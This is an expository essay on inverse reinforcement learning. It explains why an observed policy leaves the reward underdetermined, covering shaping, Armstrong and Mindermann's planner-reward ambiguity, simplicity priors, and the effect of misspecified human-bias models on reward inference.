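With the reward in the last column, the person doesn't care where they are, but enjoys travelling into town and dislikes travelling home. Both rewards have the same maximum causal entropy policy, which chooses town with probability 0.622 from either place, so we can't tell which reward is right however long we watch.

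Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, so n remain free. They prove that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions. In that setting, apart from shaping, only the rewards for things the agent has no chance of doing remain undetermined.

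The 22 features in the Pittsburgh study limited this ambiguity, because few weighted sums of road features amount to a shaping term. The limit came from the choice of features, not from maximising entropy.

In a fixed environment the ambiguity is harmless if the model of the agent's behaviour is right, because the learned reward then ranks every policy correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other: shaping, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the random outcomes of an action without changing the average reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that the Boltzmann-rational and causal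 entropy models leave only the first and third of these changes undetermined.

The two rewards in the table predict different behaviour when the person's patience or the transport changes. If the person becomes more patient and γ rises to 0.9, somebody who likes being in town chooses town with probability 0.711, and somebody who likes going there chooses it with probability 0.525. If the buses stop, anyone who sets off from home ends up back at home. Somebody who likes being in town then has no reason to set off and does so half the time. Somebody who likes going there still sets off 73% of the time, if the reward is for the decision to travel. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, in its setting, a learned reward carries over to all nearby transition probabilities only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

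These differences also provide evidence about the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent's policy for the same reward under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, determines that reward up to a constant. In the example, seeing the person's policy at discount factors of both 0.5 and 0.9 would be enough.

With only one environment, researchers need a convention to select a reward. Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 condition that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares solution and bounds the error in estimating it from a finite sample. A convention makes the answer unique, but the selected reward may not be what the person wants.

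### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that we know how the person turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They define a planner as a function p that turns a reward R into a policy π = p(R). The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots. The observer sees only the policy. To set aside any shortage of data, they suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

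Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any policy and any reward, some planner returns that policy when given that reward. One example is a planner that returns the same policy whatever the reward.

Take a commuter who wants to get to work quickly but misses a turning when tired. The table gives five explanations of the same behaviour. The last column shows what would happen if a helper took the reward at face value and maximised it:

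| Planner | Reward | What the helper does |
|---|---|---|
| Finds quick routes, but is careless when tired | Minus the travel time | Takes the quickest route |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for doing exactly what the commuter does, otherwise 0 | Misses the turning too |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for doing exactly what the commuter does, otherwise 0 | Anything the commuter wouldn't do |
| Indifferent, with the same policy for any reward | Always 0 | Anything at all |
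| The first planner in reverse | The travel time | Takes the slowest route |

The planner in the last row changes the sign of any reward it receives, then plans as the first planner would. The reward in that row is also reversed, so the two sign changes cancel. This commuter wants a long journey but behaves exactly like somebody who wants a short one.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three explanations in the middle degenerate. They fit the behavior perfectly, but we can't learn from them what the commuter wants. A mistake could also lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem showing that, whatever a helper does without knowing the reward, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss any policy could incur.

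### Why a short description doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs

The degenerate explanations look contrived, so we might expect Occam's razor to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann use the version of the razor that favors short descriptions, and measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

The shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be turned into a program for the policy by adding a few instructions that apply the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the perfect maximiser is paired with the reward "return 1 if the action is the one the policy takes, and 0 otherwise". Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most the length of the added instructions. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and the added instructions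 take 200, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,200 bits.

The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single 0 and all the others are extremely long. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the added instructions take few bits, and acknowledge that nobody has settled in general which languages are reasonable. The assumption seems mild, since each instruction takes only a line or two in ordinary programming languages.

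But the razor could still pick out the sensible pair if that pair were the shortest, even though the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit, so 200 extra bits make it about 10⁶⁰ times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture.

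Armstrong and Mindermann's main reason is that a sensible pair has to specify which decisions are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include such details. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and a person's judgement of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the sensible pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

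This is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that the sensible pair of planner and reward is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the shortest program for that behaviour works through desires and flawed planning, the sensible pair could add no complexity. A similar argument would count against the laws of physics, since we could replace them with a list of everything that happens, yet most people think simplicity favours the laws. On the other hand, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might not contain anything that divides neatly into a planner and a reward.

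The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because it differs from the sensible one only by two changes of sign. The way we write the two versions down can determine which is shorter. "Choose the route with the smallest travel time" is shorter than "choose the route with the largest value of minus the travel time". But if a reward is by definition something the person wants more of, the shorter sentence describes a commuter who wants long journeys and always picks the worst route for getting them. So preferring short descriptions may not even tell us whether the commuter likes or dislikes travelling.

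Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Measuring only the reward's complexity favours a reward of zero, and measuring only the planner's favours the perfect maximiser. We could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but we could still meet that requirement by using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

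### What Ziebart's method assumes

Ziebart's method avoids the problem by allowing only one planner. It assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, over whole paths in the 2008 version and action by action in the causal one. This excludes indifferent and reversed planners from the start.

The commuter in the earlier example takes route X on 60% of days and route Y on 40%. A Boltzmann-rational commuter does this if the reward for X is 0.405 higher than for Y. A commuter whose probabilities are proportional to exp(−reward) does the same if the reward for X is 0.405 lower. Both produce the same distribution over routes, with an entropy of 0.673 nats. Maximising entropy gives the multiplier 0.405, but to read it as a liking for X rather than an aversion, we have to assume how the commuter's choices depend on reward. That assumption makes the reward recoverable here, not entropy or simplicity.

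### When people are not Boltzmann-rational

The Boltzmann-rational model treats mistakes as random, but real ones are often systematic. Suppose someone can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 4 three steps later, and discounts by half at each step. The later reward is then worth 0.5 to them now, and they take the immediate one 62% of the time. An observer who knows that the immediate reward is worth 1, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, will conclude that the later reward is worth 0.69 rather than 4.

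According to Armstrong and Mindermann, noisy rationality explains behaviour in various data sets better than perfect rationality, but repeated mistakes in the same direction distort the inference. Results for drivers in Borlänge also count against the simplest version of the noisy model, since predictions improved when the model allowed the drivers' randomness to vary from place to place.

The inferred rewards themselves are hard to test because nobody can look up what a person really wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) therefore simulated people with known rewards and various biases, including optimism, short planning horizons and an illusion of control. They used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. If all 64 are equally probable beforehand, ignoring the behaviour gives a log loss of 4.16 nats on the true reward.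 Inference that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could give a higher loss.

An approximate model of the bias often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. In many cases, modeling the right kind of bias helped even when the assumed strength was wrong. It also helped to model someone who plans only a few steps ahead as someone who discounts steeply.

A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, an observer could learn at most log 4, or 1.386 nats, about which reward a driver had. Chan and colleagues learned 0.696 nats from drivers who planned three steps ahead, but only 0.004 from drivers who planned seven. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under every reward, while those who planned three drove off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

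*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) used data from ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misleads an observer who expects a competent pilot.

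The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then mixed it in growing proportions into a model of a nearly optimal pilot. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation's share grew, and small errors in the model never led to terrible estimates. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only one number between 0 and 1, whereas what a person wants in life has many more dimensions.

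### How much error the theory allows

For cases like this, Hong and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most a constant times the average relative entropy between the real policy and the assumed one, provided the likelihood curves strongly enough around its peak. They show that without this condition, a tiny change in the person's behavior at exactly the sampled actions can make the inferred reward badly wrong, though they consider such a case contrived and unlikely in practice.

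Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors each model tolerates. The Boltzmann-rational model still identifies the best policies if the person takes the best action most often in every state, whatever the other probabilities are. Both this model and the causal entropy model can have the wrong temperature and still rank all policies correctly, but the ranking tolerates no other error. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no errors. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong, none of the three models is guaranteed to identify even the best policy.

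Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that slightly wrong values are not guaranteed to lead to even roughly the right ranking of policies. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. At that distance, the angle between the two standardised rewards is 60 degrees.

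Shaping explains why. Suppose the person who likes being in town has a discount factor of 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90. The observer can add a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 for town, which doesn't change the predicted behaviour at 0.90. At 0.91 the term no longer cancels, and it leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, for every step that ends in town. This outweighs the person's liking for town, which is 1 per day.

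The models are also sensitive to errors in the observed policy. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two actions picks the first with probability 0.5025 if it is better by 0.01, and 0.4975 if it is worse by 0.01. A very small error in estimating the policy can therefore reverse the inferred preference.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the plain distance between reward weights, which can be small even for rewards with opposite rankings, and for assuming that only one reward fits the data best. The criticism is fair for rewards in general, but the new results concern worst-case guarantees, and an observer would have to choose a very odd reward to infer a hatred of town. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of the problems if the true reward is still among them. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown is the position of the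 pad, so the observer cannot add a shaping term. A preference for small or simple rewards can therefore be useful once we have a good model of the planner.

### Learning about the planner

Watching the person in several environments removes the ambiguity from reward shaping, but it cannot identify the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a reversed planner with a negated reward behaves like the original pair in every environment. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) raises a similar problem for AI systems that learn from their users. To a passive observer, a biased user in one environment can look the same as an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. An experimenter who sets the payoffs would know whether they had been rescaled, but would still have to assume that people want them.

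The result also means that people's biases can't be learned from behaviour if simplicity is the only guide. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn them from demonstrations on similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that it concluded this is difficult without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe the improvement over assuming Boltzmann rationality as very limited, though the 2019 paper attributed this to the imprecision of its neural network.

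Learning is more promising if we assume something about the planner. We could assume it is close to Boltzmann-rational, or study people on tasks where we know the reward and assume they plan the same way elsewhere. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) looks for biases related to people's attention. Researchers can exclude the indifferent and reversed planners by naming the possible biases in advance, but they may also leave out a bias that matters.

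Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding assumptions of this kind, which their result doesn't rule out. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and we can't learn them from behaviour alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One candidate is that people take the best action more often than any other. This excludes the reversed commuter, but it would be wrong about the person who takes a reward of 1 now instead of 4 later.

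Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. We would still need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.
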